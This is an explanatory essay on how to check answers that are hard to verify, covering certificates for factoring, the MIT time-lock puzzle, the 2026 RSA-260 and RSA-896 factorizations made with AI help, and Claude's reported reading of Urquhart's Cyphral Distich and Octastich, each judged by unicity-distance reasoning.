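# Verifying AI solutions to problems that humans find hard to check

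## What makes an answer easy or hard to check?

How hard an answer is to check depends mostly on the problem, not on the artificial intelligence (AI) system that produced it. AI systems now offer answers to problems that few people, or none, have solved. They factor challenge numbers, decipher old messages, report weaknesses in the schemes that protect digital communication, and write long mathematical proofs. Some answers can be checked in a moment with a pocket calculator, while others require months on a supercomputer or a secret that only one person holds. Computer scientists had studied this difference for decades before language models existed.

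Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from about 1960 that gave entrants five minutes to factor 8,051, or write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes (whole numbers above 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves) until one divides exactly. The search can stop at 89, because when a number is the product of two smaller ones, at least one of them is no larger than its square root, which here is about 89.7. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, 83 by 97.

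Pomerance spent the time looking for a trick and failed to solve the problem. The trick was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A contestant who spotted this would have handed in the same two numbers, 83 and 97, as one who tried the primes one by one. The marker would have checked both answers with the same multiplication, because the check doesn't depend on how the factors were found.

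The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took. The verifier is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects the answer. In *The P versus NP Problem*, the computer scientist Stephen Cook (2022) gives a rule for this case, under which the verifier accepts *b* as evidence that *a* is composite (not prime) if *b* divides *a* and 1 < *b* < *a*. Without the second condition, the product 1 × 8,053 would pass as evidence that 8,053 is composite, when it is prime. A check is sound if it rejects wrong answers, always or with a stated probability, so the rule would be unsound without that condition. A useful verifier must also accept right answers, because one that rejects everything is sound too.

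Cook's essay is the official statement of an open problem about this gap. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check within such a limit. Most specialists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. In *VP ≠ VNP*, a blog post from November, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) still called a resolution "far out of reach for man or machine". Factoring is therefore hard with the methods people know, but a better method may exist.

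The gap also affects what AI systems learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever a grader scores well, so tasks that are easy to check are also easy to grade. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that, for this reason, the gap is becoming one of the most important ideas in the field.

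### Why some answers resist checking

Some answers have no known short certificate. The Dedekind numbers, which Richard Dedekind defined in 1897, count certain rules that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. A rule qualifies only if switching an input from no to yes never switches the output from yes to no. With two inputs, six of the 16 possible rules qualify. With eight inputs, the count has 23 digits, and Van Hirtum, De Causmaecker and colleagues (2023) note that every known formula takes doubly exponential time. The answer is a number with nothing attached to show that it is right. After calculating the number for eight inputs in 1990, Wiedemann wrote in a letter, "Unfortunately, I don't see how to test it" (Pawelski and Szepietowski, 2023, *Divisibility properties of Dedekind numbers*). He knew only that the number had to be even. Another group confirmed it in 2001 by computing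 it again.

A second computation also confirmed the ninth Dedekind number, but sooner. Van Hirtum's team had a 42-digit value on 8 March 2023, after about five months of computing. Van Hirtum told Scientific American that the team estimated a 25 to 30 percent chance that cosmic rays had disturbed the chips, so they started the whole run again. Before the second run finished, Christian Jäkel in Dresden posted the same 42 digits in *A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number* (2023). According to TU Dresden (2023), Jäkel had used a completely different method, on eight graphics cards for 28 days, without knowing of the other result. Such agreement is about as convincing as evidence gets without a proof, but it requires a second full computation.

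Pawelski and Szepietowski had prepared a check that takes less computation. Before anyone knew the value, they proved that it must leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 210, and the published number does. A wrong number with no special pattern would pass this test about once in 210 tries, so the check's soundness is modest but can be quantified.

In other cases a certificate exists but is too long for anyone to read. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all share a colour. They found that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A list of the 7,824 colours is enough to certify the first result. The second requires ruling out every possible colouring,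 and the proof that their program produced takes up almost 200 terabytes. A compressed version, from which anyone can rebuild the proof, still takes up 68 gigabytes. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, produced a proof of over two petabytes for a related problem. Checking that proof took about 36 processor-years, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

Programs checked the proofs in both cases, but checking a proof does not always take less computation than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a rerun of the colouring result that took 508 processor-days to generate the proof again and 2,608, about five times as many, to check it with a program that is itself proved correct. Because of that check, nobody has to trust that the complicated search program had no bugs. Theorists expect more cases where checking takes a lot of computation.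 Cook describes a standard conjecture which implies that no system of formal proof has short proofs for every logical formula that is true in all cases.

An answer is also hard to check when the question is ambiguous. For example, the next number after 2, 4, 8 is 16 if each term doubles, but 14 if the gaps between terms are 2, 4, 6. More arithmetic can't settle which is right, because the question doesn't specify the rule. An examiner who accepts only 16 is testing whether the answerer chose the same rule as whoever wrote the question.

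A question may also be clear while its true answer is unavailable. Suppose someone claims that a rival in a sealed-bid auction has offered $40,000. Only the rival can tell whether the claim is true until the auctioneer opens the envelope. If the writer of a ciphered letter died without leaving the key or a plain copy, a reader has neither to check a proposed decipherment against and has to judge it by other means.

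Claims about how much computing a task requires are hard to check when nobody can run the computation. A cryptographer may estimate, for example, that breaking some code would take longer than the age of the universe. In the 1970s, Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American carried an estimate that a 129-digit challenge number would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. Pomerance reports that the quadratic sieve, a factoring method he invented, had factored it by 1994, though he adds that other estimates from the time were more modest. The estimate was based on the methods of its day, and no experiment could have shown that nobody would find a better one. Similarly, if a newly claimed attack needs more computing power than anyone has, experts can check the argument for it but cannot run it to confirm that it works.

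### The MIT time capsule puzzle

How hard an answer is to check can also depend on who is checking. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set a puzzle to guard a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The design came from *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), who wanted a computation that a large budget could not speed up.

Rivest multiplied two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get a 616-digit number *n*, which he published. The solver starts with 2, squares it, and takes the remainder after dividing by *n*, then repeats these steps on each result for a total of 79,685,186,856,218 rounds. Combining the final number with a scrambled text that Rivest also published gives a message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one.

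The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* works through a toy version with *n* = 253 and ten rounds. Each round squares the previous number and keeps the remainder on division by 253. Starting from 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, so the answer is 71. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can reduce that exponent, because the remainders of the powers of 2 on division by 253 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144, and 2 to the power 144 also leaves a remainder of 71 on division by 253.

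With numbers this small, the shortcut saves almost no work. With Rivest's numbers, it replaces about 80 trillion squarings with roughly two thousand, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. An outsider cannot use the shortcut, because computing (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) from *n* is as hard as factoring *n*. Rivest could therefore check a proposed final number almost at once, while everyone else knew of no way to check one except to repeat all the squarings.

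Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computation on a consumer PC. Rivest (2019) published the puzzle's message in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. It opens with "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!" (LCS was MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science). A second team solved the puzzle on 10 May, after two months of computation on specialised chips.

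Readable English is good evidence that the computation had no accidental errors, since one slip anywhere in the 80 trillion squarings would almost certainly have turned the message into gibberish. But it is no evidence against cheating, because anyone can make up a message and work backwards to a "final number" that yields it. Rivest closed this gap by including in the message, as the published puzzle announced, a value from which the reader can compute a prime factor of *n*. A forger would have had to factor *n* to fake that value. Anyone given the right final number could decode the message, compute the factor and use Rivest's shortcut to check the number.

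Rivest meant the puzzle to last 35 years, based on an estimate of how fast computers would become. His talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* explains that he assumed 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, a 13-fold speed-up by 2012 and another fivefold speed-up after that, or 65-fold in all. Fabrot's PC averaged roughly 780,000 squarings a second, about 260 times the 1999 rate. Solving the puzzle still took the expected number of squarings, but each one took less time than Rivest had predicted.

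### Four questions about a reported result

News reports often merge four questions about a result, and a good answer to one tends to make readers more confident about the others. Fabrot's solution helps separate the questions because no AI was involved and the facts are undisputed.

Is the answer right? Here the shortcut settled it.

Checking an answer includes checking that it answers the question asked. Rivest had published an exact formula, which left little room for doubt, but most problems need some translation before a computer can work on them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* confirms the colouring result "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". The checker tests only the formula, so a person still has to judge whether it matches the original problem about whole numbers. A small mistake in stating the problem can make a correct answer useless.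 For example, a program asked for two whole numbers whose product is 8,051 may answer 1 and 8,051, because the request did not exclude 1.

Whether an AI found an answer is a question of provenance (how, by whom and with what help the answer was found), which is separate from whether the answer is correct. A certificate usually can't establish provenance. The factors 83 and 97 look the same whether a contestant used trial division, saw the difference of squares or copied from a neighbour. If Rivest's primes had leaked, someone could have produced Fabrot's final number in a second, and it would have passed every test. Evidence about provenance has to come from elsewhere, such as dated messages, saved code and logs of the run. For an AI system, it also helps to know how many attempts it made, what hints people gave it, and whether the answer was already in its training data.

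A result can matter less in practice than it appears to. No form of encryption had failed when Fabrot solved the MIT puzzle, though a reader of The Register's headline could easily have concluded that one had. Fabrot did the work that the puzzle called for, and Rivest commented in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that the basic challenge of doing the squarings "remains unbroken". The practical consequence was that MIT opened a time capsule. Mathematical results can mislead in the same way, especially asymptotic results, which describe how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of the problem. Cook gives the example of a program that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size *n*. It counts as efficient by the theorist's definition, but no computer could ever finish running it on an input of size 10.

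## When does one calculation settle the matter?

One multiplication checks the factors of a 260-digit challenge number, just as it does for 8,051. In September 2026 two people announced record factorizations within 16 days of each other, and both published the factors before explaining much about how they found them.

The numbers came from the RSA Factoring Challenge, which RSA Laboratories opened on 18 March 1991. RSA is an encryption scheme that Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. Each user publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the user's messages. RSA Laboratories published a list of such numbers to learn which sizes people could factor. It generated them on a computer with no network connection and destroyed the hard drive so that no record of the primes would exist. The company ended the challenge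 in 2007 and withdrew the remaining prizes, but people have kept factoring numbers from the list.

The names on the list are confusing because numbers from the original list are named for their length in decimal digits, while those the company added in 2001 are named for their length in binary digits, or bits. RSA-260 therefore has 260 decimal digits (862 bits), and RSA-896 is only ten decimal digits longer.

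Before September the record was RSA-250, which six researchers factored on 28 February 2020, according to *Integer Factoring Records*. In their announcement, which appears in Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), they reported that they had used the number field sieve algorithm, run with the open-source program CADO-NFS, and that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years. A core-year is one processor core running for a year. Anyone who doubted the account could download the program and try it on smaller numbers.

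### How to check the factors

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". The number was enough to check the claim, because dividing RSA-260 by it leaves no remainder and gives the other factor. John D. Cook printed both factors the same day in *New RSA number factored* (2026). Stephen Weis published both factors of RSA-896, each 135 digits long, on 19 September.

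A reader can do a small part of the check by hand, because the last four digits of a product depend only on the last four digits of the numbers multiplied. Lu's factors of RSA-260 end in 0581 and 8379. Multiplying 581 by 8,379 gives 4,868,199, and RSA-260 ends in 8199. Weis's factors of RSA-896 end in 7919 and 3489. Multiplying those gives 27,629,391, and RSA-896 ends in 9391.

Checking only the final digits would catch a slip in copying them, but a forger could easily choose two long numbers with suitable endings, so the reader needs the full product. For RSA-260, that takes 16,900 one-digit multiplications by hand, plus the additions. A computer does it in a tiny fraction of a second. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggests dividing on a calculator, but most pocket calculators keep only about ten digits, so the reader needs software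 that keeps them all, such as the programming language Python. It is also safer to take the challenge number from an old copy of the list than from the announcement, because someone could multiply two primes of their own and call the result RSA-896.

The challenge asks for primes, so a checker must confirm that each factor is prime as well as multiply the factors together. The answer 7 × 15 for 105, for example, multiplies correctly but is incomplete, because 15 is 3 × 5. Trial division would take far too long for a 130-digit factor, but according to MathWorld, testing whether a number is prime seems to be much easier than finding its factors.

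The simplest quick test for primality uses the fact that if *p* is an odd prime, 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*. For 15, the power is 2¹⁴, or 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. But some composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1 and so pass the test. The smallest is 341, which is 11 × 31.

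The Miller–Rabin test is a stronger version that repeats a similar calculation with randomly chosen numbers in place of the 2. A composite number passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so its chance of passing all 40 rounds is below one in 10²⁴. Slower tests have no chance of error and are still practical for numbers of this length. Gudipati's (2026) PrimePages entry, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as a prime.

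Testing whether both factors are prime removes the need to trust RSA Laboratories, which stated that every number on its list is the product of exactly two primes. If that statement is true, any divisor of RSA-260 other than 1 and RSA-260 itself must be one of the two primes, so Lu's single number was a complete answer even without the test.

Once both steps are done, the answer is settled, because every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. The question was also exact from the start, which is rare among the problems people now give to AI systems.

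### How did Lu factor RSA-260?

Lu's post gave no method, and the first explanations were unclear. Scientific American reported that the feat "seemingly" involved no AI, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's AI agent. The only method Lu mentioned was "good old paper and pencil", which the magazine suspected was a joke. Another Cognition engineer said that Lu tested primes "by hand" and that the work may have taken at least seven months. The magazine took "by hand" to mean with computers but without AI. Lu had not answered its questions.

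The article also said that Lu had "presumably" picked primes at random and tried each one until one divided RSA-260. That can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second for seven months would have less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of hitting either factor. The mistake doesn't cast doubt on the factors themselves, and the article correctly explained how to check them.

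On 9 September Lu published a technical account, which the Root.cz contributor kjfriedo summarised in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the same algorithm and program as in 2020. Lu moved the demanding parts of the computation to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Devin agents helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and produced the factors about two weeks after the main run began. Lu stressed that this was not a new mathematical attack on RSA.

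The accounts disagree about AI, and they don't deserve equal weight. The paper-and-pencil remark and the technical account are both in Lu's own words, but Lu was seriously trying to explain something only in the technical account. The figure of seven months came from a colleague. It might include preparation before the two-week run, which would make the two times compatible, but "by hand" is hard to reconcile with agents having helped to write the code. Journalists reported that no AI was involved, but they had inferred this without being able to speak to Lu.

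Lu's figures are also consistent with each other. The three stages in the summary add up to 4,923 GPU-days. At $414,000, that comes to about $3.50 per GPU per hour, a believable rental price. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the six who factored RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation, and called Lu's result "certainly feasible". Three times the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 is 8,100. Lu reports about 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU would have done the work of about 600 of the processor cores from 2020. That is a big gain, but it combines newer hardware with better software, and Lu claims a roughly tenfold cut in the computation needed for the most demanding stage.

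Consistent figures make it unlikely that the run was invented. They are much weaker evidence of how much Devin contributed, because the run would have used the same number of GPU-days if Lu had written all the code himself. Cognition also sells Devin, so it has a reason to overstate Devin's contribution.

### What did Claude do for RSA-896?

The second record credited an AI from the start. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) described a challenge number that "I factored with Claude on September 19, 2026". Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, where Weis works. The next day, the page contained only that sentence, the challenge number and its two factors, with nothing about method or cost.

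*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), citing Weis's page, reports that Weis factored the 270-digit number by using Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that the run used up to 2,048 GPUs. It attributes the year's records to "faster engineering, not a math break". *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the GPUs were idle ones.

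These numbers pass a rough test similar to the one for Lu's. Thirty GPU-years in ten days means an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once, which is compatible with a peak of 2,048. RSA-896 also took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as RSA-260. The tracking site's formula for how the work grows predicts a ratio of about 2.6, which is close, given that the two teams may have used different GPUs and settings.

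The RSA keys that protect communication today normally have at least 2,048 bits, and neither record makes them practical to break. Eisele notes that Weis's run factored one 896-bit challenge number and did not recover a 2,048-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. When RSA-260 was factored, John Cook estimated that a 2,048-bit number would take roughly ten billion times as much work as RSA-260. The two estimates differ several-fold even after allowing for their different starting points, but both describe far more work than any existing collection of computers could do.

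Such estimates often appear in the same news story as a factorization, but unlike it, they assume that nobody finds a better method, as did the 40-quadrillion-year estimate for the 129-digit number. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that AI agents had lowered the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. The answer in *Is RSA broken?* will change for 2,048 bits only if someone produces verified factors of an unsolved number of that size, or if recognised cryptographers confirm a break, possibly without publishing the finding.

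### What a correct factor says about its origin

The factors of a challenge number are some evidence of where they came from. Nobody was supposed to know the primes, and guessing them is not feasible, so the first person to publish them must have computed them or obtained them from someone who had them. RSA Laboratories said that it destroyed the hard drive that held the primes, and there is no sign that it didn't. But the evidence is the company's statement, and no calculation on RSA-260 could detect a forgotten copy.

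Once a number's factors are public, producing them is no longer even limited evidence that a team factored it. The factors of RSA-155, for example, have been public since 1999, so anyone can copy them. A team that reported factoring it again would have to support the claim with its program and the records of the run.

On 12 November Lu also factored RSA-270, another 270-digit number, one bit shorter than RSA-896. This strengthens the evidence somewhat, because a single lucky find can't explain two factorizations, but a leaked copy of the 1991 primes could have supplied both. A better test would be for an outsider to multiply two new secret primes, share the product and ask for its factors. Someone who returned them would have shown beyond reasonable doubt that they could factor numbers of that size.

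Even that would not show whether a person or an AI agent had adapted the software. To find out, an outsider would need the successive versions of the program, the instructions the engineer gave the agent, and some record of which suggestions failed and who corrected them. Without these, it is hard to tell how much time Claude saved Weis, and the factorization alone is little evidence of how far AI models have progressed.

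Anyone with a laptop can quickly confirm the factors of RSA-896 and make the risk of error as low as they like. It is nearly as certain that a large computation produced them, because the only other explanation is a leak. The ten days and 30 GPU-years are Weis's own figures, and they are consistent with what such a job should require. Eisele relies on Weis's page for Claude's share of the work. The factors can't confirm that share, because they would be the same if Claude had done nothing.

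## How can anyone tell that an old cipher has been read correctly?

Anyone can test a proposed reading of an old cipher by putting it back into code with the proposed key and comparing the result with the original. But a wrong reading can also pass this test, because a different key may turn the same coded text into a different message. Suppose the text is SJWFS, and the writer replaced each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Moving the letters back one place gives RIVER, while moving them back 18 places gives ARENA. If the writer died without leaving the key, nothing in those five letters shows which word is right.

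Such accidents become rare as texts get longer. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long a coded text must be before a codebreaker should expect only one sensible reading. This length is called the unicity distance.

### How much text is enough?

The unicity distance is the uncertainty about the key divided by the redundancy of each letter, with both measured in bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a key that is equally likely to be any of 1,024 has ten bits of uncertainty. Redundancy is the part of a text that a reader could have predicted. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries much less, because readers can often guess it from the letters before it. Shannon had people guess the letters of a text one by one, and estimated from their success that each letter carries between 0.6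 and 1.3 bits. A common and more cautious figure is 1.5, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter.

The simplest case is a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another throughout the message. It has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 2 to the power 88.4. Each extra letter of text divides the number of wrong keys that give sensible English by about 9, or 2 to the power 3.2. Dividing 88.4 by 3.2 gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters.

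At that length a codebreaker should still expect about one false reading, so a convincing solution needs more text. *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* (Shapiro, 2026) suggests that cryptologists might require 50 percent more text than the unicity distance, or about 41 letters here. Shapiro adds that a solution based on less text is uncertain but not necessarily false, because the formula leaves out historical context.

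A much shorter text can be enough if there are few possible keys. Around 1597 a reader of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin. Shifting each letter by 12 places in the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO: LESTER, or Lord Leicester, a favourite of Elizabeth I. Only 24 shifts are possible, but there are about 110 billion sequences of eight letters. Shapiro calculates that even if 10,000 of those sequences made sense as a note, the chance of any shift producing one by accident would be about 1 in 458,000.

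By contrast, a solver who can bend the rules can find almost any message. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry chose one line of poetry, picked letters out of it and rearranged them to spell HENRY CONSTABLE, the name of a sonnet writer of Shakespeare's time. Each of those choices is part of the key. Another scholar, R. H. Winnick, noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets contain every letter of WRIOTHESLEY, the name of the poet's patron, twice over. Winnick then ran a good test by looking for the same thing in other poets' sonnets. It turned up about as often there, but Winnick kept to the theory anyway.

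### Why does the Zodiac killer's short cipher have so many solutions?

In 1970 a murderer in California who called himself the Zodiac posted a cipher of 32 symbols and a map, which together were supposed to show where a bomb was buried. The cipher uses 29 different symbols, and only three of them appear twice. If each symbol always stands for the same letter, but several symbols may share a letter, then any 32-letter reading fits the cipher as long as its 1st letter matches its 26th, its 2nd matches its 32nd, and its 6th matches its 14th.

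THE WEATHER WAS AWFUL SUNDAY AT CHURCH meets all three conditions, though nobody would propose it as the answer. At 1.17 bits of information per letter, the figure Shapiro uses, there are about 190 billion sensible English texts of 32 letters. Two letters of English match by chance about once in 15 tries, so about one text in 3,400 should meet all three conditions. That leaves more than 50 million texts. The map rules out most of them, including the sentence about the weather, but people can describe a place in miles, inches, degrees or street names, and word each description in many ways.

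It is therefore easy to find a solution and be sure of it. *Z32 Proposed Solution* (coder1987, 2026), posted on a forum about the case in a thread marked "Solved", gives the answer as IN THREE AND THREE EIGHTHS RADIANS TEN. This reading also meets the three conditions. The post links it to a triangular mark on the ground near one of the crime scenes and lists findings that would count against it, such as a radar survey that shows no sign of digging under the mark. The survey is a sensible test because it looks for evidence outside the cipher. But the post also requires any rival reading to point to a place closer to a known crime scene and to have physical evidence there. Millions of readings fit the symbols equally well, and a rival's failure to meet those requirements would not make this one right.

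The solution to the Zodiac's 340-symbol cipher, which three codebreakers found in 2020, is much easier to confirm. Even if each of the cipher's 63 different symbols could stand for any letter, the unicity distance would be about 93 letters. The killer also scrambled the order of the symbols and made spelling mistakes, which both raise that figure, but a length of 340 leaves a wide margin.

### How did Claude read the Cyphral Distich?

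Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish writer and royalist, ended his book *Logopandecteision* (1653) with a puzzle called the Cyphral Distich. A distich is a pair of lines of verse, and this one is two lines of 32 numbers. The journal *Notes and Queries* put it to its readers in 1899, and the cipher historian Klaus Schmeh later listed it among the top 50 unsolved encrypted messages.

In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026), writing for the AI testing company Vals AI, reports that Anthropic's model read the cipher in 44 minutes without further help. Urquhart's book contains 32 numbered petitions, which he called Proquiritations, and a poem beside the cipher promises honest readers their "own heart's wishes". Claude connected the 32 petitions, many of which end with a wish, to the 32 numbers in each line of the cipher.

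The first number in a line refers to the first petition, the second number to the second petition, and so on. The reader counts that many words into the petition and takes that word's first letter. For example, the 11th number in the first line is 70, and the 70th word of the 11th petition begins with K. The two lines decode to "O God uphold King Charls the Second and" and "make him the supreme ruler of this land". They rhyme, as a distich should, and they suit a royalist.

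The rule also explains why earlier attempts failed. Many people had assumed that each number always stood for the same letter, and had counted how often each number appeared. But in the first line alone, the number 5 stands for O, N and S, because it refers to a different petition each time.

The reading has 64 letters, which at 3.2 bits each contain about 205 bits of redundancy. Fixing the rule and the book leaves almost nothing to choose. Jaff notes one exception, where the count works only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" is a single word. Allowing a one-word shift at any one of the 64 positions adds 7 bits of freedom. The model may also have tried many rules before this one, but even a billion of them would add only 30 bits. Subtracting both from 205 leaves about 168 bits, so the reading cannot be an accident if the words are where the account puts them, which anyone with the petitions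 can check by counting.

Jaff's instructions made a checkable result more likely. Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that already had solutions or "could support many plausible answers", which would rule out the 32-symbol Zodiac cipher. Jaff also steered it away from the hardest targets, such as the sculpture cipher Kryptos K4, so the result is weak evidence of how well models do on those.

### A longer test, with errors

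Urquhart had published a similar puzzle, the Cyphral Octastich (eight lines of verse), a year earlier in *The Jewel*. It has 285 numbers, counting a short closing line. After deciphering the Distich, Claude tried the same idea on the Octastich, with pages in place of petitions. The book has 284 numbered pages, and each number gives the position of a word on the corresponding page.

The result is a prayer that begins "Great Lord, mantaine that regal familie" and ends "Amen, so be it". Its eight lines rhyme ABABABCC, though the rule does not require this. It also contains the odd word "sweigh", which, according to the model's account, comes from a Scots word for controlling power. A dictionary of older Scots records the phrase "to bear the swey" from about 1600, and the poem uses the same expression.

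By the model's count, however, only 231 of 275 readable positions match exactly, and the other 44 are one to three words off. (Subtracting the nine unread letters from 285 gives 276, so the count may leave out one number.) The account attributes most of the mismatches to the transcription, such as hyphenated words, "&" signs and a Greek phrase that the transcribers left out. But a sceptic may treat every mismatch as a free choice by the solver, and ask whether so many choices could have produced a prayer from meaningless text.

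One can count the choices in bits. There are about 2 to the power 170 ways to pick which 44 of the 275 positions are wrong, so that choice takes about 170 bits. Each of the 44 could be one, two or three words too early or too late. Choosing among these six possibilities takes about 2.6 bits per position, or 114 bits for all 44. From the 159th number onwards the page count also slips by one, and choosing where that happens and in which direction adds about 9 bits. The total is roughly 290 bits.

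At 3.2 bits per letter, 275 readable letters contain 880 bits of redundancy, about three times as much. The unicity distance with all of these allowances is about 92 letters, far shorter than the text, so the allowances don't undermine the reading.

The case for this solution would fail if the rules were much looser. If the solver could move up to three words in either direction at every position, there would be seven choices for each letter, or about 772 bits in all. The unicity distance would then be about 241 letters, leaving a margin of only 14 percent, well below the 50 percent that Shapiro suggests. With up to four words in either direction, the nine choices at each position would add almost as much freedom as the 3.2 bits of evidence each letter provides, so a longer text would barely help. The case therefore depends heavily on the 231 exact matches.

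This calculation assumes that Urquhart's English is as predictable as modern prose, although loose spellings such as "mantaine" make it less so, while metre and rhyme make it more so. It also assumes that a wrong rule would produce all 26 letters equally often. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the errors would have to add up to almost 600 bits to change the answer. A more serious concern is that the counts come from the model's own account. Claude wrote a program that prints the page, word and letter for all 285 positions, so the counts are easy to check against the same transcription.

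Urquhart also nearly always used the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed, and all 231 exact matches follow this habit. Someone enciphering by hand would probably work this way, scanning down the page and stopping at the first suitable word. A wrong rule would often lead to a word with another word starting with the same letter higher up the page, whether or not the decoded text made sense. The habit therefore supports the rule separately from the English text it produces.

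### The nine unread letters

Nine letters in the fifth line, between "and" and "this usurp'd authoritie", remain unread. The rule gives C-O-N-E-R-T-H-T-O. Eight of the nine match the rule exactly, so the printer or Urquhart may have made a mistake. According to the model's report, dropping letters, shifting pages and correcting possible misprints all failed to produce English.

OVERTHRO is a reasonable guess at the correct reading, and someone could test it against a printed copy of the book. Without the C, six of the remaining eight letters match, and a royalist might well have asked God to let the king overthrow a usurped authority. But the guess requires deleting one letter and changing two others, and these changes were chosen to reach a word that suits the sentence.

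Mistakes in part of a cipher do not invalidate the reading of the rest. According to Scientific American, in 2000 the software engineer Gil Broza solved a cipher that Edgar Allan Poe had published. His solution revealed more than two dozen typesetting mistakes but still gave a long, coherent passage about a warm spring afternoon.

### Is the cipher in the original book?

A correct reading of a faulty or forged copy would reveal little about Urquhart. Jaff worked from an edition of Urquhart's works that the Maitland Club printed in Edinburgh in 1834. A comment on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, a short post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), raised a doubt about that edition. The commenter quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage which said that the 1653 copy in the British Library ends without the two lines of numbers. kjfriedo's Slovak headline, *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373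 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, translates as "AI has apparently solved a 373-year-old cipher, but has opened a new bibliographic problem".

The 1834 edition rules out a recent fake, since the numbers were in print long before computers existed. If the British Library copy does lack them, they might be a later addition, and another commenter suggested that unauthorised copies with additions could exist. But copies of books from this period often differ, because binders left out leaves and owners lost them. According to the model's account, for example, the Octastich is on a final gathering of leaves that is missing from the copy used for the standard online transcription of *The Jewel*. One copy without the Distich is therefore weak evidence that Urquhart did not write it.

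The Octastich also makes a later forgery less likely, since the forger would have needed to use the same unusual method in two different books. A single 1653 copy with the Distich printed in it would answer the objection. The model found no free page images of the 1652 book, so it recommended checking the Octastich's unread letters and near misses against a physical copy or a 1983 edition.

A commenter on Schneier's post also linked to a document labelled as a refutation of the Distich reading and dated 1 September, the day after Vals AI's announcement. Another commenter asked whether more historical cryptanalysts would weigh in. To refute the reading, a critic would have to show that the words at the stated positions begin with other letters, or that the solver had far more freedom than the account describes. A page missing from one copy would not show either, though it could affect who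 gets credit for the cipher.

### Confirmation from other documents

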